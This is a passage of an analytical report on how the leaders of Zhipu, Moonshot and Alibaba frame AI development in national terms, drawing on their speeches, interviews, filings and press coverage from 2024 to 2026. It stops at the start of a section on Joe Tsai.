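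The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) that it listed the ten companies because they had advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The bureau did not say which research it meant or what the Chinese military had done with it.

Zhipu replied on WeChat the same day. As Zhang Yushuo (2025) reported in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*, the company strongly opposed the decision, which it said lacked a factual basis. Zhipu said it had all the core technology it needed to develop AI models, so the listing would not significantly affect its business. It promised its users and partners world-class products and said it had always worked to the highest safety standards.

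Outsiders can't test the denial, because the American government published its conclusion without the evidence. The claim about core technology is partly right. Zhipu designs and trains its own models and didn't need an American company's permission to continue. But it doesn't make chips, and management wrote in the 2025 results that demand for computing power had exceeded supply since February 2026. They attributed the shortage to customers' rapidly growing use of AI agents, not to American restrictions. Zhipu also kept growing despite the American listing. Its revenue rose by 132% in 2025, to 724 million yuan, while its net loss rose to 4.7 billion.

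Zhipu's reply to the American blacklisting was commercial in tone. The passages that Zhang Yushuo quotes seem meant to reassure customers, and they don't complain of foreigners seizing China by the neck (*qia bozi*), though the blacklisting was an obvious occasion to do so. By March 2026 Zhipu was talking more about self-reliance. In its results, management stressed "computing power autonomy" and said that the GLM models ran about as efficiently on Chinese chips as on the best international ones. The efficiency claim is about running finished models, which is easier than training them.

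### Selling "sovereign AI" abroad

On 25 June 2025 OpenAI made Zhipu the lead item in its newsletter for Washington readers. OpenAI's *Chinese Progress at the Front* described Zhipu as one of the start-ups that represent the Communist Party's hopes of building self-reliant, globally competitive AI. It reported that Zhipu was offering governments and state-owned firms in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Kenya "sovereign AI", which usually means AI that a country runs on equipment it controls. Zhipu's version included national language models, private hardware built with Huawei, and advice on governance. OpenAI also listed Zhipu's procurement contracts with the Chinese government, its work on national technical standards, and its leaders' frequent contact with Party officials, including Premier Li Qiang.

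OpenAI also claimed, without giving a source, that the goal was to "lock Chinese systems and standards into emerging markets" before American or European rivals could. Zhipu did not immediately respond when Kritika Lamba of Reuters asked for comment. Lamba also pointed out that OpenAI's own programme, OpenAI for Countries, helps governments build sovereign AI in coordination with the US government. Quartz's *OpenAI says a Chinese startup is gaining ground in the global AI race* makes the comparison more bluntly, describing locking in one country's systems as "pretty much what OpenAI is trying to do" for American interests. OpenAI's list of countries and products is useful, but its account of Zhipu's purpose comes from a competitor that gains if governments see buying from Zhipu as siding with Beijing.

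Zhipu's leaders also describe this business in national terms, though more warmly. The week before OpenAI's report, Liu Debing said that while developing large models at home, "we also hope to contribute China's AI power to the world". Axios' *OpenAI flags China's global ambitions* (2025) quoted the line only in English. To an English reader, "AI power" suggests a great power extending its reach. If Liu used the common Chinese expression 贡献力量 (*gongxian liliang*), to contribute one's strength, his meaning was closer to "do our part". Either way, the framing is national because he presented a company's exports as China's contribution, but he didn't say that anyone else had to lose.

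In the 2025 results, management wrote that Zhipu was no longer merely "exporting software" but supplying "national-level large model infrastructure" under a sovereign AI model, where "national" refers to the customer's country. Management turned to China a few paragraphs later, writing that Zhipu wanted to become a "global factory" for high-quality tokens, using Chinese energy, chips and data centres, and so to move from "Made in China" to "Intelligence in China". Two months later, Liang told his investors that the country could play a similar manufacturing role, although he emphasised low cost and Zhipu insisted that it was not competing on low prices.

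Quartz cites the investor Nathan Benaich's argument that countries pursuing sovereign AI end up depending more heavily on the powers that supply the chips and software. A government that runs Zhipu's models on Huawei hardware would reduce its dependence on American suppliers by relying on Chinese ones, though open weights would at least let it keep running the model if Zhipu withdrew. Governments may also find it harder to avoid choosing between the two. According to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), the White House was drafting plans in August 2026 to make countries pick a side in the AI competition between the United States and China.

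### What Zhipu told investors

Zhipu's shares began trading on 8 January 2026, according to HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices*. Caixin Global's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025) reports that the offer price of HK$116.20 a share valued the company at HK$51.8 billion ($6.7 billion). Zhipu had lost 2.36 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, largely because of computing costs, and planned to spend 70% of the proceeds on research into general-purpose models.

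The prospectus made a mostly commercial case. According to etnet, a Hong Kong financial information service, its main claim was that Zhipu ranked first by 2024 revenue among China's independent developers of large models and second among all developers, with 6.6% of the market. "Independent" here means that a company isn't part of a larger technology group, not that it does without foreign technology. Zhipu was comparing itself with Chinese rivals, and it argued that some businesses would rather not buy AI from a giant that might compete with them.

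Zhang Peng had argued something similar shortly before the listing, when the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke interviewed him for *China's AI Dragons Must Survive 'Involution' to Conquer the World*. He told her through a translator that Zhipu's mission had been AGI since 2019, and that open models mattered partly because they stop a few gatekeepers from monopolising the technology. He bristled at foreigners who attribute everything in Chinese business to government subsidies. He said the low prices were a stage the industry was passing through.

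Zhipu's nationalist language became more prominent after it listed. On 9 July 2026 the company arranged to sell up to 19.8 million new shares to professional investors at HK$1,588 each, almost 14 times the January price, to raise about HK$31.4 billion. It had already spent more than 93% of the money from the listing. In explaining the sale, the directors cited a commitment to "full-stack indigenous innovation" and the aim of "establishing a standard-bearer for China's original technology" in world AI. But they planned to spend the money on ordinary business needs: research, computing power, acquisitions and working capital.

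### Tang Jie's speech at AGI-Next

Tsinghua and Zhipu jointly hosted the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January, and Tang convened it. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot and Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, also gave talks. DeepSeek did not attend. ChinaTalk worked from a Chinese transcript by the technology account Cyber Zen Heart and cut it by half. Geopolitechs' *A Conversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* is a smoother and freer English version of the panel discussion.

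Tang's talk was mainly about research. He described Zhipu's progress in coding and agents, and said Chinese models, including Qwen and Kimi, kept overtaking one another. He then addressed the excitement over China's open models. Some people might think Chinese models had surpassed American ones, he said, but "the real answer is probably that our gap might still be widening", because most American models are closed. He said Chinese companies were playing at open source to make themselves feel good, and the gap had not narrowed as much as they imagined.

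Chinese companies can fill the top of an open-model ranking simply because the strongest American companies don't take part, so success there is poor evidence that they are catching up. To show that the gap is growing, Tang would have needed to compare Chinese models with the closed American ones at several dates, and he offered no such comparison. He did hedge his claim with "probably" and "might".

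Published accounts dropped some of the hedges. Caixin Global's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) presents the warning that the gap was wide and could grow as coming from the speakers in general. The two translations also differ in how confident Tang sounds, both in the speech and in the discussion that followed.

| Tang's subject | ChinaTalk | Geopolitechs |
|---|---|---|
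| The gap with American models | "our gap might still be widening" | "may not have narrowed" |
| Zhipu's chance of finding the next major method | "hope it happens to us, but it might not" | "make sure we're the ones leading it" |
| What perseverance could bring | "maybe the ones who make it to the end will be us" | "we may just end up winning" |

In ChinaTalk's version he is gloomier about the gap and more modest about Zhipu. The Geopolitechs version reads as more nationalist, and its last line sounds like a prediction of victory, whereas ChinaTalk's last line is about persevering.

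### Would a Chinese company lead the world?

The panellists spent most of the session discussing products, agents and new training methods. In his last question, the moderator, Li Guangmi, asked them to speak as a national side. He asked how likely it was that the world's most advanced AI company would be a Chinese team in three to five years, and what it would take "for us" to turn from followers into leaders.

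Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI for Tencent, thought the probability was "quite high". He said that once someone has shown a thing can be done, Chinese teams quickly reproduce it and often improve on it, as they did with electric vehicles. But he said China would still need to make its own lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, and build better software for its hardware. Its companies would need business customers willing to pay, at home or abroad. Above all, China needed more people prepared to bet on unproven ideas, because its researchers still preferred safe problems.

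Yao's optimism is in some tension with an answer he gave earlier in the discussion. When Li asked which company was most likely to lead if a new paradigm, meaning a new basic method of building AI, emerged in 2027, Yao named OpenAI. He can hold both opinions if he expects the lead to go to whoever best develops a known method, as happened with electric cars. But if the lead goes to whoever finds the next method, his optimism depends on Chinese researchers changing their habits within a few years.

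Lin Junyang called it a dangerous question, since one isn't supposed to pour cold water on such an occasion. He estimated that the United States had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He said OpenAI and others put a great deal of theirs into research on the next generation of models, while serving customers used up most of Alibaba's. He saw some hope in the shortage, because it forces engineers to fit their algorithms closely to their hardware. But in 2021, Alibaba's chip designers had asked him what models would look like in three years, the time they needed to produce a chip, and he hadn't dared to commit himself. The basic design didn't change, and he regretted not pushing the chip designers harder.

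When Li pressed him for a number, Lin said 20%, which he called already very optimistic given the historical factors. According to Geopolitechs, Li then asked whether the widening gap in computing power frightened him. Lin replied that he cared more about being useful than about rankings, and could accept not being the best in the world.

Several news reports gave a slightly lower figure, which turned Lin's estimate into an upper limit. Business Today's *Stretched thin* (2026), citing Bloomberg, and OODA Loop's *China AI has 'less than 20%' chance to exceed US* both give "less than 20%". John Liu's *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* quotes Lin as saying "Below 20 percent". Both translated transcripts give 20%. Reporters may have heard a word that the transcript left out, or someone may have merged Lin's number with his remark that it was optimistic.

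The press distorted Yao's position more seriously. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reports that officials from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu all warned that China lacked the resources to rival the American leaders. Business Today likewise attributes views like Lin's to Tencent and Zhipu. This coverage gave readers abroad the impression that the panel had unanimously admitted weakness, when in fact Yao, though worried about chips, was the panel's optimist about who would lead.

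Yang Qiang, a professor at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, compared AI with the internet, which began in America before Chinese companies caught up and produced applications such as WeChat. He gave no figure, but he was more hopeful about consumer products than about business software.

Tang answered last and gave no figure either. He first admitted a gap in research, especially between the two countries' corporate laboratories. But he thought that China was improving and that people born in the 1990s and 2000s were far better than their elders. He joked that his own generation was the unluckiest, because the previous one was still working, the next had already arrived, and the world had skipped his.

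Tang then described three opportunities for China. The first was that it now had clever young people willing to take large risks, and he named Lin, Yao and the Kimi team. The second was that the national context, competition between large and small firms, and the business environment might be improving. Lin had complained that delivery work took up his team's time, and Tang said "the government and the country may be able to help with" giving such people more room for real innovation. The third was up to the researchers. He said conditions would never be perfect, but they were lucky to live at a time when things were improving, and if they stubbornly kept going, they might be the ones who made it to the end.

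Tang left out the probability. He began with an admission, complimented his younger competitors, made a mild request to the state, and ended by calling for persistence. His "us" seems to mean the Chinese research community, since he praised people at three competing companies. This is a gentle form of national framing that doesn't depend on America failing.

### Honest assessment or lobbying

Semafor mentions a less innocent explanation from an analyst of Chinese technology, who suggested that the speakers were trying to persuade Beijing to allow purchases of powerful Nvidia chips. The timing fits, because President Trump had announced a month earlier that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and the Chinese government's restrictions were therefore becoming the main obstacle for many buyers. Lin's answer fits this explanation best, since he attributed the gap largely to computing power and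 worked for Alibaba, which the American government later cleared to buy the chips.

It suits Tang much less well. Zhipu was on the Entity List, so even with Beijing's approval it would have needed an American licence that it was unlikely to get. Tang had also argued during the discussion that just adding data and computing power was the dumbest way to improve a model. He said a company could spend one or two billion on it and gain very little, and he proposed judging progress by "intelligence efficiency", the gain in ability for each unit of investment. He would probably not have chosen that theme if his main purpose had been to get more chips. Li made the plainest appeal for resources, closing the panel with a call for more capital and computing power for young Chinese researchers.

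Zhipu certainly needed money, but it emphasised its strength when it reported to investors or asked them for funds. In January 2026 Tang had treated enthusiasm for open models as comforting but said it hid the real gap. In March, however, management announced that Zhipu's models had consistently ranked first in the world among open ones, and wrote of "sustained generational leadership". In its July share sale, the company presented itself as a standard-bearer for Chinese technology. If Zhipu had admitted weakness to raise money, the admission ought to be prominent in what it told investors.

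What they said also holds up fairly well. Epoch AI's figures for the two countries' shares of the world's AI computing power differ by a factor of about seven, slightly below the bottom of Lin's range. Liang later gave his investors the same diagnosis in private, although he was raising money at the time. The panellists probably meant what they said. Lin could have been sincere and also glad if an official was listening, since a real shortage is the best argument for relieving it. Tang's motives are easier to separate, because he asked the state for room to do research.

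### Zhang Peng on a race without a single winner

In 2026, Fang Sanwen, the founder of the investment platform Xueqiu, asked Zhang Peng whether the world's four or five main developers of general-purpose models might eventually be reduced to one. Zhang's intuition, as translated in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, was that they would not. He expected the number to shrink because models are so expensive to build. But he thought one company's advantage wouldn't let it take the whole market while the technology was changing quickly, there were many directions to explore and the market kept growing. He saw a single dominant company as more likely once innovation slowed.

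Fang also asked what the United States and China were competing over, and Zhang described a contest between "two different development paths or philosophies of AI". He said American companies concentrate capital and talent on reaching the furthest frontier. It is harder in China to gather such resources in a few firms, he said, so the Chinese path puts more weight on certainty, wide access and a return at every stage. He compared this path to a bird that keeps laying eggs along the way instead of flying straight to its destination. He added that China still had to keep up in innovation and could not fall too far behind.

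Zhang said that the top American firms go from zero to one, and that China takes an invention from one to a hundred. He attributed this to history and culture and thought it would probably last. Liang had objected to almost exactly this division of labour in 2024, which he saw as a habit of freeriding that China should outgrow. Both men described their work in terms of what China does, but Zhang did not think China had to be first for the work to be worthwhile.

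Zhang's view suits Zhipu's interests. He conceded that it could not match the big platforms' spending on computing power, so it needs a market with room for several survivors. It is still notable that the head of the most state-connected of the four companies expressed this view to Chinese investors. If there is no single winner, a company that falls a few months behind loses customers and pricing power, but its rival does not gain a permanent lead. That weakens the race argument, though Zhang did not draw that conclusion, and his forecast of greater concentration later would give companies a reason to hurry now.

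### The forecasts eleven months later

Li asked about 2029 to 2031, so nobody on the panel has been proved right or wrong yet. But the models released since January mostly count against Tang's suggestion that the gap might be widening. The best open models have stayed about as far behind on average as DeepSeek's R1 was in early 2025, and in November Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Moonshot's Kimi K3, came closer than that. Tang could still be right about models that American companies haven't released.

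When Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in August, it said the model had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity test and had closed the gap in coding, Semafor reported. But Epoch AI's broader comparison in October still put it at least six months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Winning one test doesn't show that a company leads the field, which is close to the point Tang had made about open-source rankings.

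None of this settles whether Yao or Lin was closer to being right, because Chinese companies can shorten the delay without taking the lead. The leading model was still American in early December 2026. Yao's optimism would gain support if a Chinese laboratory introduced a method that American companies then had to copy. If that happened while Chinese companies still had a small fraction of America's computing power, it would also count against Lin's explanation.

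## Moonshot: a founder who speaks of AGI and open models more than of China

Yang Zhilin of Moonshot wasn't among the four panellists whom Li Guangmi asked whether a Chinese team would lead the world. He had spoken earlier at the same event, mostly about training methods. Yang rarely brings up China himself, which makes him a useful test of whether all the leaders of Chinese AI companies describe their work by what it does for the country. When he does discuss China, he is usually answering an interviewer's question about it or speaking to a state newspaper.

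### Tsinghua, Carnegie Mellon and back

Yang comes from Shantou, in southern China. According to a profile by Caixin Global, he entered Tsinghua in 2011 to study thermodynamics, switched to computer science and joined the laboratory of Tang Jie, who later founded Zhipu. He then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. One of his advisers was Ruslan Salakhutdinov, who was running AI research at Apple at the time. Yang also interned at Meta and Google, and in 2019 he published two influential papers on language models, Transformer-XL and XLNet. Transformer-XL let a model take more text into account, and handling long texts later became Moonshot's first speciality.

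Apple tried to recruit him, including for a post in China, but he preferred to start a company because he thought large technology firms were too slow to turn research into products. His first company, Recurrent AI, worked with Huawei on Pangu, an early Chinese-language model, and he contributed to Wu Dao, a model project at the Beijing Academy of AI. He left Recurrent AI in early 2023 to found Moonshot. The company's Chinese name means "the dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album.

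Caixin explains Yang's choice to come home in terms of speed, though a founder with his history could easily present it as service to his country. Yang seldom talks to the media and has no public social media account, so the evidence of his views is limited to a few interviews and speeches.

### The interviews of 2024

On 21 February 2024, Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese publication for technology investors, published a long interview with Yang by Li Guangmi and two others. In the English version, ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*, Yang uses the word "China" once, in a sample question about the country's capital that he uses to explain probability. He never mentions the United States. He talks repeatedly about OpenAI, as both a competitor and a model to learn from, and says he wants to combine its idealism about technology with ByteDance's business sense. He comes closest to a regional comparison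 when he says the "Asian mindset towards commercialization" has its merits. Asked about AI's effect on society, he said that "AGI will be inherently global".

Yang explained that last idea eight days later, when Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News asked whether he wanted to create the Chinese OpenAI. He said he didn't want to make China's version of anything, and that Moonshot didn't necessarily want to be an OpenAI either. His reason was commercial as much as idealistic. He thought no AGI company could survive for long in a single regional market that relied on protection from foreign competitors, because AGI would need a very large number of users.

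Zhang Xiaojun brought up China and the United States more often than Yang did. OpenAI had just shown its video generator, Sora, while Chinese companies were still trying to match GPT-4, and she asked if that made him anxious. He called the gap an objective fact that would last for some time, though it might be shrinking. He thought two or three years of patient groundwork would give the top Chinese companies a better chance of leading in some areas. He didn't expect the two countries to develop fundamentally different kinds of AI. He listed geopolitics as one of several reasons chip prices fluctuated, and predicted that supply would not be a major bottleneck for the next year or two. Five months later, Liang Wenfeng called the chip bans DeepSeek's main problem.

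At a press session in November 2024, a journalist asked Yang about competition from ByteDance's chatbot. He replied that achieving AGI would be a great outcome no matter who did it. His answer shows no nationalism, but ByteDance is also Chinese, and he might have answered differently about an American rival.

Yang's opinion of open models has changed much more than his opinion of China. In the Tencent interview he said that open models were behind closed ones and would probably stay behind. He argued that a company with a leading model would have little reason to give it away, while one that had fallen behind might do so to disrupt the market. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 then turned investors' attention from user numbers back to model quality. According to Caixin, Moonshot cut its advertising, abandoned a model called K1 and concentrated on K2, which it released with open weights in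 July 2025.

### AGI and the "upper bound" of civilisation

Yang's talk at the AGI-Next summit on 10 January 2026 was full of formulas, and ChinaTalk summarised it instead of translating it. He explained how Moonshot's models had learned twice as efficiently from each token of training data, and how a new architecture, Kimi Linear, processed long tasks six to ten times faster. He also said future models would need more "taste", because the tokens that different models produce aren't interchangeable the way electricity is.

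Yang ended with the question of whether anyone should build AGI at all, and quoted an answer from Kimi, Moonshot's own model. In ChinaTalk's paraphrase, Kimi's answer was that giving up AGI would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation, and that people cannot let fear halt progress. Yang repeated it to an audience of researchers as a reason to continue.

Unlike the race argument, Yang's argument doesn't depend on rivalry between countries. If both sides agreed to slow down together, anyone relying on the race argument would have to change position. Yang's reason would still hold, because humanity would still be forgoing whatever AGI might make possible. But it is only an argument against giving up. A company that delays a release by six months for testing hasn't given up the upper bound of anything, so someone could accept the whole quotation and still want a slower pace. At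 least in ChinaTalk's summary, Yang didn't say how much delay he would count as fear.

### Davos

Eleven days later Zhang Yutong, Moonshot's president, took part in a session on "China's AI+ Economy" at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The session's title refers to a government plan to spread AI throughout the economy, and the moderator was from CGTN, the state's international broadcaster. Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy* (2026) includes a transcript.

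The moderator brought up China by asking Zhang what she thought of its approach. She praised its large manufacturing and retail industries, which give companies many places to try out AI, and its public's openness to new technology. As evidence of that openness, she cited a figure that 85% of Chinese people consider self-driving cars safe. Later she praised the country's habit of building infrastructure first, which makes electricity and data centres cheap.

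When the moderator asked what support had mattered most, Zhang pointed to Moonshot's own work, saying the company had matched the best models "by only using 1% of the resource" of comparable frontier laboratories. "We don't have the luxury to just scale up the compute", she said, so the company did fundamental research and then the engineering to make it work at scale. She gave no budget or chip count, and "resource" could mean money, chips or the cost of one training run. The figure is much lower than Liang's one-twentieth and is best read as a boast about efficiency.

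She didn't explain why Moonshot lacked that luxury. The export controls were an obvious reason, but a three-year-old start-up would have had far less computing power than OpenAI in any country. She then said that the need for efficiency defines AI development in China, which presented her company's constraint as a national trait. But she described China as a good place to build things and didn't mention overtaking anyone. Hisham Alrayes, who runs a financial group in Bahrain, was the panellist who talked about winning a race.

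### The Zhongguancun Forum

On 25 March 2026 Yang gave a keynote at the opening of the Zhongguancun Forum, a government-backed technology conference in Beijing. He called it "Open-source AI: accelerating the exploration of the limits of intelligence". Li Wenyao (2026) covered the speech on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of the state newspaper *Global Times*, in an article titled *杨植麟:以底层创新重塑全球AI技术标准,输出智能时代中国方案* (roughly, "Yang Zhilin: reshaping global AI technical standards through fundamental innovation, exporting a Chinese solution for the intelligent age").

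The words Li Wenyao quotes directly are much less grand. Yang said that making large models essentially means turning more energy into intelligence. He then named three components that nearly everyone has used for about ten years: the Adam optimiser, which adjusts a model's parameters during training; residual connections, which carry information from one layer of the network to the next; and the attention mechanism. He said that many things people used to regard as standard could now be challenged.

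Yang's main example was a technique called attention residuals. Language models ordinarily use attention to draw on earlier words. Moonshot also applied it across the network's layers, so that each layer can draw selectively on the layers before it. Yang said this added only 2% to the cost and made training noticeably more efficient.

The report turns this into a national achievement through the word 标准 (*biaozhun*), "standard". Yang was talking about the default parts that an engineer uses without thinking, but in the headline the word suggests rules that one country sets and others follow. Li Wenyao then credits Moonshot with establishing a Chinese technical approach for a new generation of AI, and the article closes with "Chinese wisdom and Chinese solutions", stock phrases in official speech. None of this is in Yang's quoted words. He may have said something similar elsewhere in the speech,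 but a reporter who wanted a national message would have had good reason to quote it.

Yang came closest to national framing in an interview the same day with *China Daily*, the state's English-language newspaper. *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work* reports him as saying that Chinese firms increasingly see themselves as drivers of structural change in AI, and that this is a defining strategy for China. The next sentence is a quotation saying that China's willingness to share its models could speed up innovation worldwide while "giving it a distinct edge over more closed ecosystems". The newspaper doesn't name the speaker, though the surrounding paragraphs are all about Yang. He also praised the Chinese education system for producing many skilled people at a competitive cost.

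The rest of the interview was about business. Yang predicted that once models were equally good, companies would compete on how quickly they could build "token factories", and that open models might then win because more people could build on them. He suggested that tokens could one day stand in for GDP. Like Zhipu's management and Liang that spring, he used the factory image to connect his company's sales to the country's prospects.

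Much of the technology in the March speech was the same as in January, including Kimi Linear and the emphasis on getting more from each token, but the setting had changed. Researchers heard Yang defend AGI on behalf of civilisation, while readers of the state press were told that his inventions were a Chinese contribution. That difference came partly from Yang's own words in the *China Daily* interview and partly from reporters. Moonshot had also gained a commercial reason to praise openness since the 2024 interviews. Yang's travels that spring don't suggest that he had picked a side, either. Li Wenyao notes with pride that Yang had recently spoken at Nvidia's annual conference.

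### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any open model before it. In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI promised to release the weights by 27 July. Willison (2026) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that they arrived that day as a 1.56-terabyte download.

Moonshot wrote in its post that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and repeated at the end that users would notice the gap. The scores in the model card *Kimi K3* fit that description. On DeepSWE, a programming test, K3 scored 67.5 against 70 for Fable 5 and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 beat both on SWE-Marathon, which sets very long programming tasks, scoring 42 against 35 for Fable 5 and 39 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Moonshot noted that Fable 5 had fallen back to a reduced mode on 35% of those tasks, which may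 have lowered its score.

Outside rankings were similar. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reported that K3 came fourth in the world on Artificial Analysis's general index. It was also the first open model to top the web development leaderboard run by the testing company Arena. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

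Neither the launch post nor the model card mentions China, the United States or export controls. According to Yicai Global's summary, Moonshot said it published the weights to spread advanced AI more quickly and promote research towards AGI. Signs of the controls appear only in the details of its tests. Moonshot ran some tests on Nvidia's H20, the weakened chip for the Chinese market, instead of the H100 specified in the official version. It also tested K3's ability to write code for chips from "an alternative vendor", which it didn't name.

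Moonshot didn't claim self-reliance for K3. It didn't disclose what hardware it had used for training, although it is a partner of Huawei. By contrast, the delivery company Meituan had released a model with 1.6 trillion parameters in June and announced that it was trained entirely on Chinese chips, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The company's private celebration was no more patriotic. Staff gathered at a Beijing nightclub on 24 July, where a screen flashed slogans such as "K3 Scale Up!" and "To the Moon!", according to The Wire China's *The Moonshot Moment* (2026).

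Commercial motives explain the open release well enough. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told Scientific American that publishing weights lets a company spread its influence even if it doesn't have enough hardware to serve every user itself. The company can still sell subscriptions and access to its own copy. The release also roughly fits Yang's 2024 prediction that companies behind the leaders would be the ones to open their models, since Moonshot itself said K3 was behind the leaders.

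### How K3 became a national event

The nationalist framing came from others. The Beijing city government announced the model on 18 July as the work of a "Beijing-based enterprise". In *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), it otherwise followed Moonshot's technical description, but it described the model as "close to" the American leaders, where Moonshot had written that it "trails" them.

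Three days later, Global Times' *Why have China's large AI models taken the world by storm* (2026) presented K3 as evidence of a "Chinese approach", in contrast to the West's more closed one. According to the commentary, China's technological catch-up "belongs not only to China, but also to the world". That sentence combines national pride with universalism, and open weights make this easy because foreigners can download the model themselves.

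*Science and Technology Daily*, which ran the *qia bozi* series in 2018, argued in *Chinese AI Wows the World with Continuous Innovation* (2026) that years of export controls had benefited Chinese companies by forcing them to innovate with limited computing power. It made much of its case by quoting the BBC, Axios and an American academic, whose praise is better evidence of national success than a Chinese newspaper's own. The state news agency Xinhua had done the same for the previous model a year earlier, quoting praise from the journal *Nature* in *Chinese AI model Kimi K2 marks 'another DeepSeek moment'* (2025).

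American coverage framed K3 in national terms at least as much. The Information asked what K3 "really means for the U.S.-China AI race". Analysts in Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) thought it narrowed the American lead and showed the limits of the chip controls. Part of the shock came from the timing of the launch. About a week earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", as The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* pointed out.

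K3 is weaker evidence about the controls than these reactions suggest. Without knowing which chips Moonshot trained it on, nobody can tell whether the company managed with few chips, found a way to use many American ones, or relied on Huawei's. American companies' complaints about distillation also leave doubt about how much of the result was Moonshot's own, although Arena's chief executive thought K3 helped to answer those complaints.

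The launch also came a day before Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a call for global cooperation. O'Brien (2026), in the Associated Press report *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*, thought this was probably no coincidence. That may be right, but the timing doesn't show that officials chose the date. Moonshot had a booth at the conference and may have wanted something new to show there.

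O'Brien also quoted Salakhutdinov, Yang's former adviser in Pittsburgh, who mentioned neither country in his reaction. Salakhutdinov called K3 a "huge win for the open-source community" and said it felt like only yesterday that Yang had graduated from his lab.

Moonshot may not always be free to choose openness. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Chinese government agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights. Moonshot was not among the companies named. But if the government restricted downloads, Yang could no longer describe openness as both China's advantage and a gift to developers everywhere, as he did in March.

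## Alibaba: a global company between Chinese and American audiences

Alibaba's leaders answer to more audiences than Liang, Tang or Yang do. The company has shareholders in New York and Hong Kong, sells cloud services on several continents and designs chips that compete with Nvidia's. A remark that pleases officials in Beijing can alarm officials in Washington, and investors and foreign customers will read it too. Chief executive Eddie Wu and chairman Joe Tsai mostly talk about markets. When Wu speaks in national terms, he is usually talking about chips.

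### A partner and rival of American companies

In September 2025 Alibaba Cloud operated in 29 regions worldwide and was about to open its first in Brazil, France and the Netherlands, according to Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*. Alibaba also announced that month that it would build Nvidia's robotics software into its AI platform. Meanwhile, its chip unit, T-Head, had developed a processor that the state broadcaster CCTV compared with Nvidia's H20. T-Head was reportedly supplying about 72% of the AI chips for a data centre that the state-owned carrier China Unicom was building in Qinghai.

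In November 2026 Wu told investors that large state-owned firms were among the customers driving demand for Alibaba's AI, according to Wallstreetcn's transcript of the call. He also said that Apple would launch Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, for Chinese users in December with Qwen built in.

Alibaba can pay for much of its AI work itself. Tsai said that e-commerce supplies about $25 billion a year in free cash flow for this work, Constantin reported in *Joe Tsai* (2026). Alibaba therefore has less need than a start-up to attract money by talking about a mission.

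### Eddie Wu on superintelligence

Wu gave his best-known speech on 24 September 2025 in Hangzhou, at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual gathering of developers and customers. He said AGI now appeared inevitable but was only a beginning, and that it would lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that surpasses human ability and improves itself.

Wu described three stages. In the first, models learned from text people had put on the internet. In the second, which he thought had already begun, they use tools and write code to carry out tasks for people. In the third, they will improve themselves, which Wu said requires them to learn continuously and take in raw data from the physical world. For example, a car company's chief executive plans next year's model from customer surveys. He thought an AI with direct access to the vehicles' data could design a far better car.

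Every stage needs more computing power, which Alibaba sells. Wu predicted that large models would become the next operating system, with Qwen as its "Android", and that perhaps only five or six cloud platforms in the world would be big enough to run them. Alibaba was investing 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) in AI infrastructure over three years, "with more to follow". He said its data centres would use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

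In the speech, Wu presents China as an industry and a market rather than a national cause. He names the country three times in Geopolitechs' transcript, twice when thanking developers for their contributions to technology in China and the world, and once when calling Alibaba Cloud's infrastructure "China's top and one of the world's leading". He doesn't mention the United States, export controls or self-reliance. He expects superintelligence to benefit humanity, which he says will become stronger than at any time in history.

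A shorter translation in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (afraw, 2025) leaves out all three references to China, but afraw's commentary gives the speech a national meaning. In it, afraw argues that the world had seen Chinese technology companies as fast manufacturers and imitators, and that one of them was now offering its own vision of the future. afraw also calls the speech the first serious promotion of superintelligence by a major Chinese technology company, after years of caution following the regulatory action against Jack Ma's companies that began in 2020. Liang and Yang had been talking about AGI since 2023 and 2024, so the speech was new because it came from a large listed company.

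Wu repeated the message on 7 November at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which the Chinese government organises. According to Zhang (2025) of TMTPost, he again focused on the need for huge cloud infrastructure. State press coverage of Yang's speech at the Zhongguancun Forum presented the technology as a Chinese contribution to the world, but Zhang's report did not.

Wu was optimistic about how people would live alongside superintelligence. Jack Ma, Alibaba's best-known co-founder, had sounded more guarded that April, when he said that AI should serve people and not lord over them (Ding, *Alibaba's Jack Ma wants AI to serve, not lord over, humans*, 2025). Ma contrasted people with machines and did not mention rival countries.

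### Joe Tsai on the race and on open models

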